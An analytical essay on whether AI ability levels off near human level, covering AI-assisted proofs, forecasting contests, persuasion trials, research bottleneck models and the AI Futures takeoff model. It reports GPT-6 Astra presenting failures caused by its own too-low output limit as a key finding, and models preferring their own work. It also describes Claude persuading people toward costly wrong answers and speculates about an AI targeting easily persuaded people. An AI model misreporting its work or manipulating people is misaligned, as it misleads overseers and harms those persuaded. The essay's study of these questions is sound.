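The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is the conjecture that certain zeros of the zeta function all lie on one line. The positions of these zeros determine how closely the prime numbers follow their average density. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in November that he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Alpöge guided the approach, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

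Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to calculate. The determinant of a matrix is a sum of products, some with minus signs, and there are fast ways to compute it. The permanent is the same sum without the minus signs, and the proofs show that no method can compute it with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only as a power of the matrix's size. AI wrote both proofs, according to Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026).

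In 1946, Paul Erdős proposed the unit distance conjecture, which says that the number of pairs of points in the plane that can lie exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. An internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture in May, and nine outside mathematicians checked the argument, The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026).

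The Jacobian conjecture concerns polynomial formulas that turn one set of numbers into another. According to the conjecture, if the formulas' Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number at every point, then other polynomial formulas can reverse them. By July, people using Anthropic's model Fable had a counterexample in three dimensions, which makes the conjecture false in three or more dimensions. Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), notes that the counterexample is very quick to verify and highly unlikely to have come from a brute-force search.

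These results show that AI can go beyond what people have already done, but they are weaker evidence about how far above human ability it can go. Mathematicians might have solved all four problems eventually, and nobody can say how many years of work each would have taken. The Riemann proof was also a joint effort, at least at the start, so it is better evidence about a mathematician working with AI than about AI alone.

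It is also unclear how much of the success came from better ideas and how much from a large amount of ordinary work. The first version of the Riemann proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A version of 76,000 lines followed five days later, and Michael Rubinstein confirms in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it is also correct. The first version was over 200 times longer than necessary, so its length is little evidence of how hard the problem was. The Jacobian counterexample is better evidence of good judgment about where to look, because a large search alone would probably not have found it.

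### From games and proofs to other fields

Games and proofs have fixed rules and results that are easy to check, and games also allow unlimited practice. Stockfish's developers test each proposed change over tens of thousands of games and keep it only if the improvement is statistically significant. By November 2026 their testing system had played more than ten billion games. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and matched the Stockfish of the time after four hours. Most other work has none of these advantages. For example, nobody can run billions of mergers or peace negotiations to see which approach works best.

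Ord suggests that this difference could create a separate ceiling on performance. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He thinks performance might level off where there is no reliable way to score an answer, even with unlimited computing power. The history of AI gives some support to this caution about generalising. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but for more than two decades afterwards, superhuman chess was almost no help in predicting when machines could do original mathematics.

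Mathematics is a better guide than chess, though, because a system can't practise on the Riemann hypothesis a million times or pick the idea it needs from a list of legal moves. It can practise on easier theorems, and a proof checker can reliably verify its proofs. The 2026 results therefore show that fixed rules and easy checking can be enough even when a problem is new and the range of possible ideas is unlimited, but they don't show what happens without easy checking.

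One argument holds that games and proofs refute a ceiling near human level. If human brains were close to the best that any thinking system could be, machines could not have got far beyond people at chess, which people have studied for centuries and played for a living. Evolution did not shape the brain for engineering, law or AI research any more than for chess or number theory, so it would be an odd coincidence if the best people in those fields were close to the limit.

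A sceptic can still argue in two ways that a particular field has a low ceiling. One is that nobody could find better answers, perhaps because the future depends on details that nobody can observe. The other is that better answers exist but AI developers have no way to train a system to find them. Neither argument follows from a general limit on intelligence, and neither can be assumed to hold in every field. The second also depends on current training methods, which could change.

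There is strong evidence against a general ceiling near human level, but only weak evidence that AI will surpass people by the same margin in every field. The handicap matches suggest that a fairly modest advantage in resources can cancel even a huge gap in skill, if the weaker side has time to think.

Results in AI research are harder to check than in mathematics but easier than in diplomacy. A computer can measure whether a program runs faster or whether a new training method lowers a model's error rate. But each test of a training method uses up computing power, and no quick test shows which line of research will matter most in two years. If quick checks that use little computing power are what allow AI to go far beyond people, it should do so first in writing and speeding up code, and later, if at all, in deciding what to work on.

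## Whether more intelligence keeps paying in an unpredictable world: forecasting and persuasion

A chess position or an unproved theorem stays the same while a program works on it, but most of the world keeps changing, and some of it depends on details too small for anyone to observe. In fields this unpredictable, the best possible answer may be only a little better than what skilled people already produce. Much more intelligence would then bring little extra benefit in those fields, even if it achieved a great deal in games and mathematics.

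### How chaos limits prediction

A system is chaotic if small differences in its starting state grow exponentially, so that two almost identical starts soon lead to quite different outcomes. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. If the starting error is E₀, and the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches E_max, then it stays useful for

T = 2 × log₂(E_max / E₀) days

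Halving the starting error adds two days to the range of a weather forecast. Making the measurements a thousand times more accurate adds 2 × log₂(1000), or about 20 days, and another thousandfold improvement adds only another 20. In the real atmosphere the gains are smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones, and the usual estimate of the limit is about two weeks.

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, written for the research group AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) used chaos to dispute the common assumption that there is "ample headroom" above human ability in virtually every field. They imagined a superintelligence that has unlimited computing power and memory but must obey the laws of physics. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out perfectly precise measurement, and chaos can turn an error the size of an atom into a visible one surprisingly quickly.

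In pinball, for example, an error in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. If the position is known to a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction will be off by more than a centimetre after three collisions. Knowing the position a million times more precisely, to the width of an atom, delays an error of that size until the twelfth collision.

The calculation proves that some abilities have a ceiling, but it doesn't show how close people already are to it. A limit on prediction is also not necessarily a limit on control. A good pinball player can't foresee twelve collisions, but can keep the ball in play by reacting whenever it comes back to the flippers. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* accepts the limits on prediction but denies that they would stop an AI from outsmarting humanity. A reader commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* made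 the related point that a sensible user would ask such a system for plans that don't rely on predicting unpredictable things.

Steering of this kind requires a way to act and quick feedback on the results. Where both exist, as in trading or running a power grid, an AI could gain a great deal by reacting faster and better than people, even if nobody can predict the system. A government that has to wait ten years to find out whether a school reform worked can't correct its course this way.

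### Strategy over long periods

*AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, a 2022 essay by the computer scientists Barak and Edelman, extended the argument from weather to strategy. Over a short period, a sophisticated forecast is much better than a rule of thumb. As the period gets longer, the sophisticated forecast gets worse until it is no better than the rule of thumb, after which extra ability helps very little. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be far better than a human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human one.

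They also argue that people usually make the wrong comparison. An AI with long-term plans would be competing with people who have AI engineers and advisers of their own, not with people as they are today.

Barak and Edelman's evidence on leadership comes from the Swedish army's entrance tests. Men who became doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 above average, though they earned three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman say that if rapid information processing were the key to running a large company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average.

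The Swedish figures are weak support for a ceiling. In the same table, executives' scores rise with company size, from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.85, so ability may help somewhat even in this job. Companies also choose executives for their contacts, experience and confidence, which would keep the average score down even if intelligence helped a lot. The data also cover only humans, so they don't test intelligence far above the human range.

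They also make an argument about training. Suppose an AI gets a reward only at the end of a long series of actions, and each action has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. About 37 per cent of attempts with 100 actions will reach the end, but only about four in 100,000 attempts with 1,000 actions will. This is an obstacle for one way of training AI, which developers can partly avoid by rewarding shorter pieces of work, but it isn't evidence about whether better long-term strategies exist.

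One reader of the essay objected that scientists plan for the long term too. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof. Another reader said that an AI needs to find only one brilliant strategy, whereas Barak and Edelman have to show that none exists. That is a fair complaint about the burden of proof, but the AI would also have to distinguish that strategy from the many that look just as good and fail, which is largely a matter of forecasting.

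### AI against professional forecasters

Forecasting has the best data of any part of this dispute. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that much forecasting error can't be eliminated because the events themselves involve chance, and that trained people are already close to the limit of accuracy. They predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams with simple software. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

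The blogger Scott Alexander generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, but in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) he calls this prediction a great test case. If AI matches the best human forecasters and then stops improving, the human level may be special in some way, and AI might stop there in research too. If AI far surpasses them, he would expect it to far surpass humans in other skills as well.

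Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that fits the prediction well, because the humans are a team of ten professionals who can see and discuss each other's forecasts. *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026) describes the design. Between January and April 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 events, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals forecast 99 of the same events, with three days for each. Neither side could see the other's forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots using only the questions that the professionals had not answered, and combined their forecasts into a team forecast. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

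score = 100 × ln(p_bots / p_professionals)

where each p is the probability that the team gave to what actually happened. If an event happens after the bots gave it 50 per cent and the professionals gave it 60, the bots score −18. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Contest | Bot team's average score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
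| January to March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The last row comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026). On yes-or-no questions, an average of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18 per cent less probability than the professionals did. At −0.26, the shortfall is about a quarter of 1 per cent, far too small to distinguish from luck. The best individual people are still narrowly ahead. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, compared with nine in the spring.

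A second test gives a similar result. ForecastBench asks AI systems about events that have not happened yet, so they can't look up the answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July. The institute's earlier report, *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, gave November 2026 as its central estimate for parity.

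The superforecasters in this comparison last made forecasts in 2024, and the institute adjusts statistically for the fact that they and the AI systems answered different questions. *Not So Fast*, from Good Judgment, a company that employs many superforecasters, objects that AI is being compared with people who stopped taking part two years ago. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the answer, but the institute itself warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. The Metaculus contests don't have this problem, since people and AI systems answer the same questions in the same week.

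Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But an AI on its way to far better forecasts would also pass through the human level, and its scores would look like these for a while. The bots closed nearly all of the gap in about a year, and the further change from spring to summer could have been chance. Another year of scores near zero would favour a limit close to the human level, while a clear and growing lead would count against it.

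Market prices offer some further evidence for a limit. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current prediction-market price for some questions, and *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) tested whether any of them improved on it. Among the forecasters with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the price and none reliably did better, including the superforecasters' median forecast. The price may already contain most of what anyone could know about these events, or nobody may yet have built a system good enough to find the rest.

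### Small advantages over many decisions

de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, gives a forecaster's account of where the bots' strength comes from. A year earlier he had written that language models could not compete with the best people, and he now thinks they are close. (He also works with Preseen, a company that builds forecasting AI.) In his view AI still has worse judgment than people, but makes up for it with thoroughness. In half an hour it can do research that would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic.

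Thorough AI forecasts are also cheap. Alexander paid $8 for one that took five minutes and cited 212 sources, whereas a team of human superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks. Even if AI never becomes more accurate on a single question, people can afford to ask it about thousands of decisions they now make by guesswork.

A tiny advantage can make success nearly certain if someone uses it often enough. A bettor who wins 51 per cent of independent, equal bets at even odds has about a 54 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 bets and about a 98 per cent chance after 10,000. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. If each bet increased the money by 1 per cent on average, that growth would take about 1,100 bets in a row.

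Alexander asked whether the AI could do it again and reach $200 billion. The founder said no, because there is only so much easy money on Kalshi and rivals with similar systems were now competing for it. So small advantages add up only until the opportunities run out or others gain the same advantage. They are also much less useful for one-time decisions. A bettor can get rich despite losing 4,900 of 10,000 bets because the results average out, which can't happen when a government makes a single decision about whether to go to war.

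### Trials of persuasion

Barak and Edelman doubt that intelligence gives much power over other minds. They say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone or a child out of a toy has seen how little a large advantage in intelligence can achieve. Trials with adults have found that AI is more persuasive than ordinary people, though not enormously so.

In a trial that Francesco Salvi and colleagues published in 2025, 900 people took part in short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Without those facts, its persuasiveness was statistically indistinguishable from that of human debaters.

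Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues came closer to testing persuasion against self-interest. Their 2025 trial paid some of its 1,242 participants for answering quiz questions correctly. Either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to persuade the quiz takers to pick a particular answer, which was sometimes wrong, and the human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. The quiz takers went along with Claude about 68 per cent of the time and with people about 60 per cent. Claude was also better than people at leading them to wrong answers, which cost them money.

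That is some evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor but does not refute them. The human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no special training, and the quiz takers had only small sums at stake. However, AI has improved a great deal since both trials, so the results may well understate what current models can do.

A much larger trial, led by Kobi Hackenburg, is more informative about what makes AI persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51 per cent, and better instructions by up to 27 per cent. Making models larger mattered less. This fits the idea that more general intelligence makes a model only modestly more persuasive, although a model's size is a rough measure of its intelligence. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

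All three trials used brief conversations with recruited participants. An AI with a real goal could talk to someone every day for months, or approach a million people and concentrate on the few who were easiest to persuade. The second method wouldn't require the AI to be better than a good salesman at persuading any given person.

### When the slowest step sets the pace

Extra intelligence might achieve little because the world is unpredictable, but also because most projects need things that intelligence can't supply. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed thinking about the "marginal returns to intelligence". In economics, the marginal return to labour is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays the same. Amodei similarly asked how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. He also asked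 what becomes scarce once intelligence is plentiful.

In the simplest case, a fifth of a project can't go any faster and AI speeds up the rest by a factor of s. The whole project then speeds up by

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/s)

If AI does four fifths of a project ten times as fast as before, the whole project goes 3.6 times as fast. If AI does its part a hundred times as fast, the project goes 4.8 times as fast. Even if AI does its part instantly, the project can't go more than five times as fast, because the remaining fifth still takes as long as before. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

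Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a more general model. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones who introduced the growth equation.) Research consists of many tasks, and the rate of progress is proportional to a kind of average of the output r from each task:

(average of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The number θ describes how severe the bottlenecks are. At θ = 1, overall output is an ordinary average of the task outputs, so a huge output on one task can make up for a poor one elsewhere. At θ = −1, it is the harmonic mean, as in Amdahl's law, and the weakest tasks matter most. If two equally important tasks each have an output of 1 and one output becomes infinite, the ordinary average becomes infinite too, but the harmonic mean only rises from 1 to 2.

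Jones also lets researchers move money between tasks, which can raise the fivefold limit. Suppose θ is −1, spending starts out even across all tasks, and AI makes four-fifths of them practically free. If spending on the last fifth stays the same, progress becomes five times as fast, as before. But if the laboratory spends its whole budget on that last fifth, those tasks get five times the resources, and progress becomes 25 times as fast. This works when more money gets more of the slow tasks done, such as by running more experiments side by side, but not when the slow task is waiting five years to see whether patients stay healthy.

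Jones finds that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He starts from a research budget in which a third of the money goes on machines and other non-labour inputs, and sets θ at −1. If those inputs became infinitely productive at their present tasks, progress would be only 2.25 times as fast. If infinitely productive AI also took over a quarter of the tasks people now do, progress would be 4 times as fast. It would be 9 times as fast if AI took over half of those tasks and 225 times as fast if it took over nine-tenths, so most of the gain in this model comes from automating the last few human tasks.

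These results depend heavily on θ. In earlier work, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones studied hundreds of scientific and technical fields and estimated a θ of about −1 for the typical field. But the estimate comes from comparing teams of people, so it may not hold for AI that is far outside the human range. Jones supports the estimate with an example from his own subject. In a minute, a computer can do a calculation for a statistical analysis that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet progress in understanding the economy has not sped up nearly as much. The example is convincing for tools that do one narrow task, but less so for AI that could also choose the question, find the data and write up the result.

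The limit also varies between fields. Jones expects very large gains in pure mathematics and software design, where thinking is nearly all of the work, and much smaller ones in particle physics and drug development, where experiments take up a large share. People disagree about where AI research falls between these two groups.

One reply to this kind of arithmetic, in Amodei's essay, is that a step that can't go faster today may not always be necessary, because intelligence can be used to look for a way round it. For example, researchers might find a laboratory test that replaces a slow experiment on animals. The protein-folding system AlphaFold similarly replaced months of laboratory work with a calculation. Jones replies that AlphaFold has not by itself made drug design much faster, because the other steps remain. Even Amodei, who is optimistic about redesigning slow steps, expected AI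 to speed up biology about tenfold, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. That would transform medicine, but it is far less than a thousandfold speed-up.

### Where measurement has begun

Researchers now measure short-term forecasting regularly, and the tests are improving. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to collect new forecasts from superforecasters in autumn 2026, which would address Good Judgment's main objection. Alexander expects the contests to show clearly by about mid-2028 whether AI forecasting plateaus near the level of the best humans.

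Those contests mostly test predictions of what will happen, whereas someone choosing a plan needs to know what would happen if they carried it out. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, puts these conditional forecasts first among the abilities that still need testing. They are hard to score because only one of the possible plans is carried out. For small decisions, such as which advertisement a company should run, researchers could choose between plans at random many times and compare the results with the forecasts. A company can't do this with large decisions such as mergers.

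Researchers could also measure the quantities in Jones's model. He points to PaperBench, a test in which AI tries to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, divided into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. A test like this shows what share of the work AI can do and at what cost. Experimenters could estimate θ by varying the effort put into each task and measuring how much the final result changes.

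Long-term strategy is much harder to test. Barak and Edelman note that even human executives are difficult to judge, since Steve Jobs did far better at Apple than at his other computer company, NeXT. A fair trial would need many similar companies, some run by AI and others by people with AI advisers. It would have to last perhaps ten years, and the AI would be out of date long before then.

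## How much better-than-human research judgment would speed up AI progress: the AI Futures Model

Choosing an experiment means forecasting which one will be most useful, and an AI that did this better than people could use the skill to help build its successor. The AI Futures Model is the most detailed attempt to estimate how fast that feedback loop would run. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the model in December 2025, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains it. Earlier that year, the group had published a scenario called *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026), that AI in it goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year.

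Davidson and Houlden measure AI's contribution to research as an equivalent number of extra workers. Lifland and his co-authors think it is more natural to measure research taste. If there is a software intelligence explosion, they expect better taste to be its main cause.

### How the model works

The model has three stages. In the first, AI gets better at coding until it could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, its taste improves until it matches the best human researcher. In the third, AI does all the research and keeps improving until it approaches a limit that the authors have built in. The same equations apply throughout, starting with

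research effort = T × X

T is taste, the value a company gets from each experiment it chooses to run. X is experiment throughput, roughly how many experiments the company can run. Throughput depends on coding labour and computing power, which the AI Futures Model treats as mild complements. If coding became free and instant, computing power would still limit how many experiments the company could run. The estimate of how much faster research would go in that case is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent range of 2 to 201 times.

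Software efficiency S then follows a version of the growth equation:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × T × X

As before, β reflects how much harder progress gets as software improves. Better software also raises effective compute E, which is training computing power multiplied by S. Taste depends on effective compute:

T = k × E^m

Here k is a constant, and m is the number of times taste doubles each time effective compute doubles. If m is 0.25, for example, effective compute has to double four times for taste to double once.

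To see what taste can do by itself, hold computing power and coding fixed. X is then constant and E rises only as fast as S, so T is proportional to S^m. Putting that into the equation gives

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β)

so the percentage growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β). If m is larger than β, taste improves faster than research gets harder, and progress accelerates. The authors call this a taste-only singularity. The algebra is the same as in the first growth equation, with m in place of λ, but here the AI researchers get better instead of more numerous.

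The table shows how the growth rate changes as software improves, taking the starting rate as 1.

| Gain in software efficiency | m − β = +0.2 | m − β = −0.067 | m − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.6 | 0.86 | 0.63 |
| 100-fold | 2.5 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 1,000-fold | 4.0 | 0.63 | 0.25 |

After three tenfold gains, progress is about four times as fast in the left-hand column and about a quarter as fast in the right-hand one. The middle column is close to Lifland's median case from December 2025. In that case, according to the AI Futures Model, each doubling of the research speed-up takes 20 per cent longer than the one before if only taste improves. In the equations above, each doubling of taste takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the last, and the AI Futures Model's arithmetic is consistent with a β of 0.315 and an m of 0.248. In the older model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took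 only about 0.7 times as long as the last.

### Where the value of m comes from

Nobody has measured m directly. The authors build it from two other estimates, one about people and one about AI.

The first is the spread of taste among human researchers. The AI Futures Model assumes that a researcher at the 99.9th percentile, about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, gets 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher. It also assumes that taste follows a lognormal distribution, so each standard deviation multiplies it by the same factor, about 1.5.

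The second estimate is how fast AI moves up this scale. The AI Futures Model bases it on how quickly AI moved through the human range on various other measures, and assumes that taste would behave similarly. With an m of 0.248, AI needs roughly 200 times more effective compute to go from the median researcher's taste to the best researcher's.

The model then continues the same curve past the best human. One of its milestones, the superintelligent AI researcher, is above the top human researcher by twice the gap between the median and the top. That puts it 9.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of 3.7³, or about 50. Reaching that level from the top human's takes nearly 40,000 times more effective compute, before allowing for the built-in limit. If taste followed a bell curve that far out, fewer than one person in 100 billion billion would have that much, so no study of human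 researchers could check the figure of 50.

A reader who had spent an hour with two of the model's authors commented that he had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would find research ideas 50 times better. Lifland replied that the model's built-in limit makes taste grow more slowly than a pure exponential, and that a survey gives some support to the exponential within the human range. Twelve people had estimated how much better the best researchers are than those at the median and at the 90th percentile. Their answers implied that a standard deviation near the top adds about as much as one lower down. Lifland said to take the survey with a huge grain of salt, and it covers only the human range.

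The result is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. If the best researcher were worth 5.3 median researchers instead of 3.7, and everything else stayed at Lifland's medians, m would equal β. A survey of twelve people is probably too small to distinguish 3.7 from 5.3. MacAskill and Moorhouse's factor of hundreds for exceptional researchers would put m far above β. But that figure describes whole careers, in which early success brings money, students and attention, while the model's input is the value of one well-chosen experiment inside an AI company.

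The estimate of AI's speed relies on historical data about skills people know how to score, because they can't track AI's progress through the human range on other skills. Developers can also train AI on the skills they can score. If taste is harder to score than most of the skills in the data, AI may acquire it more slowly than estimated.

### What the model predicts, and why its authors expect a faster takeoff

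Because the inputs are so uncertain, the AI Futures Model runs many simulations with different values. With Lifland's settings, 38 per cent of the simulations contain a taste-only singularity, and 17 per cent are at least as aggressive as the *AI 2027* model. The median simulation takes about five years to get from automated coding to superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that exceeds the best humans at virtually all mental work by twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

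Many simulations without a singularity still reach superintelligence fairly soon, because the company keeps buying chips and coding keeps improving. In others, the explosion slows down and stops, and further progress comes only as computing power grows.

Lifland and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo expect a faster takeoff than the model predicts. Lifland's median is two years and Kokotajlo's is a year and a half. With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 43 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives within three years of automated coding. He raises that to 60 per cent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production and on the wider economy. He also thinks that a company with a vast supply of AI labour would switch to kinds of research that need fewer experiments, though people disagree about whether better thinking can replace experiments.

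Lifland thinks that unknown mistakes in the model probably make it too fast, but that the reasons to think it too slow are stronger. These adjustments are judgment calls, and they more than halve the median, so the headline forecasts come only partly from the equations. Kokotajlo writes in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* that he trusts the model less on the speed of takeoff than on when takeoff will begin. He expected little new evidence about takeoff speed during 2026, and thought that disputes about how to model it mattered more than better parameter values.

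The AI Futures Project's first revision of 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), was about when takeoff would begin. Kokotajlo moved his median date for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his by a similar amount.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published that summer, changed the takeoff forecasts in both directions. Earlier forecasts assumed that new algorithms would help immediately. The update includes the time it takes to train a new AI model that uses them, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, who joined Lifland and Kokotajlo as a forecaster, worried that there might be other such delays that nobody had thought of, so he set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations.

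In the other direction, early results from a forthcoming test of research taste persuaded Lifland to raise his median for the best researcher's advantage from 3.7 to 4, and his median for how fast AI climbs the scale from 2.1 to 2.3. Halstead chose 4.35 and 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his values of about 4 and 3.

These small changes matter because the model is close to the dividing line. With β and the other parameters held at Lifland's 2025 medians, his new figures raise m from 0.25 to about 0.29, still just below the β of 0.315. Halstead's figures give about 0.36 and Kokotajlo's about 0.38, both above β. This calculation is rough, since each forecaster sets the other parameters separately. But it suggests that three people who share a model, an office and most of their evidence can still disagree about whether better taste would be enough for an explosion.

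### Tests of AI research taste

Researchers have begun to test AI's taste directly, and the results vary a great deal with the kind of judgment involved.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* tested Claude models on the small decisions that make up a day's research. Staff went through sessions from early 2026 in which Anthropic researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. They picked 129 moments when the researcher was about to take a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each what it would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model from November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and its best from April 2026 won 64 per cent.

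The researcher was known to have gone wrong at those moments. Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20 per cent of the time. At those rates, AI would beat the researcher more than half the time only if more than two thirds of all decisions were bad. The judge was also a Claude model, which might favour suggestions that resemble its own. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is more informative than either figure alone, because every model faced the same moments and was judged the same way.

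AI does much worse at judging whole research proposals. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score AI-written proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and rescore the proposals. The comparison used 92 pairs of proposals for which the researchers were confident and the scores were far apart. Other researchers agreed with the preferred choice an estimated 77 per cent of the time. The best AI, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, and almost every model's performance was statistically hard to distinguish from guessing.

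Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with each other only 53 per cent of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A reader commenting on *TASTE* calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that the AI had done very little thinking, so neither had given a considered opinion. In any test of this kind, the right answer is whatever the researchers prefer, so an AI with better taste than theirs would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them.

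Tests based on actual results avoid this problem. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which of two research ideas would do better on standard benchmarks. For ideas about language processing, the model was right 64 per cent of the time and human experts 49 per cent. On the forthcoming P-Zero Research test that influenced Lifland, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks whose answers can be checked, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Opus 5 scored close to chance on the safety proposals of Baig and colleagues. The two tests differ in many ways, but the contrast is consistent with AI having gone furthest in fields with reliable checks, as in games and mathematics.

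It is harder to check whether somebody can spot research that will matter in the long run. *TastyBench* uses how quickly a paper gathers citations as a stand-in, and tests whether AI can predict which approaches will do well. This method is cheap and needs no experts, but citations also reflect fashion and how well known the authors are.

The research group Epoch AI has tested whether AI can do the whole job. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents had to invent a way to improve a model's training. The target was the gain from a recently published human method that the agents had never seen. Their best attempts achieved 15 per cent of that gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The experiment had only one target, and a human team looking for the same improvement might also have failed.

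Epoch also tested AI on its own staff's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that AI could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run. In one pilot study, GPT-6 Astra set the output limit too low for the models it was testing to finish their answers, so 22 per cent of the runs produced nothing. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Epoch repeated the exercise a month later with newer systems, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In the research tasks, they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which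 is a serious fault in a system meant to choose between ideas.

As of late 2026, AI is competitive with researchers on short decisions and on questions with checkable answers, but well behind them at planning a project and interpreting its results. The AI Futures Model also requires the rate at which taste improves as effective compute grows. Anthropic has a partial measurement of this, because it ran the same test on successive models. To get m from it, the company would also need to know how much effective compute had grown between those models and how much a better next step speeds up progress. A win rate of 64 per cent could reflect many small improvements or a few that saved weeks of work.

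### Better researchers or more of them

The dispute over taste is partly about whether a superhuman researcher could do things that no number of ordinary researchers could. In the AI Futures Model, this can be true, because extra coders eventually run into a shortage of chips, while better taste multiplies the value of every experiment the chips allow. At the low end of the model's range, infinite coding labour only doubles the speed of research, and doubling taste would do the same.

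Chess provides some evidence about how far numbers can make up for quality. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the world champion, played a game over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. Kasparov won after four months. Discussion and numbers made the crowd far stronger than its typical member, but not as strong as one exceptional player.

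The opposing view is that the returns to taste must level off because research results are partly luck. An invented example shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a company has 100 ideas whose payoffs follow a bell curve, and it can test only one. An ordinary researcher's forecasts have a correlation of 0.3 with the real payoffs. On average, this researcher will pick an idea 0.75 standard deviations better than a typical one, while someone with perfect foresight would pick one 2.5 standard deviations better.

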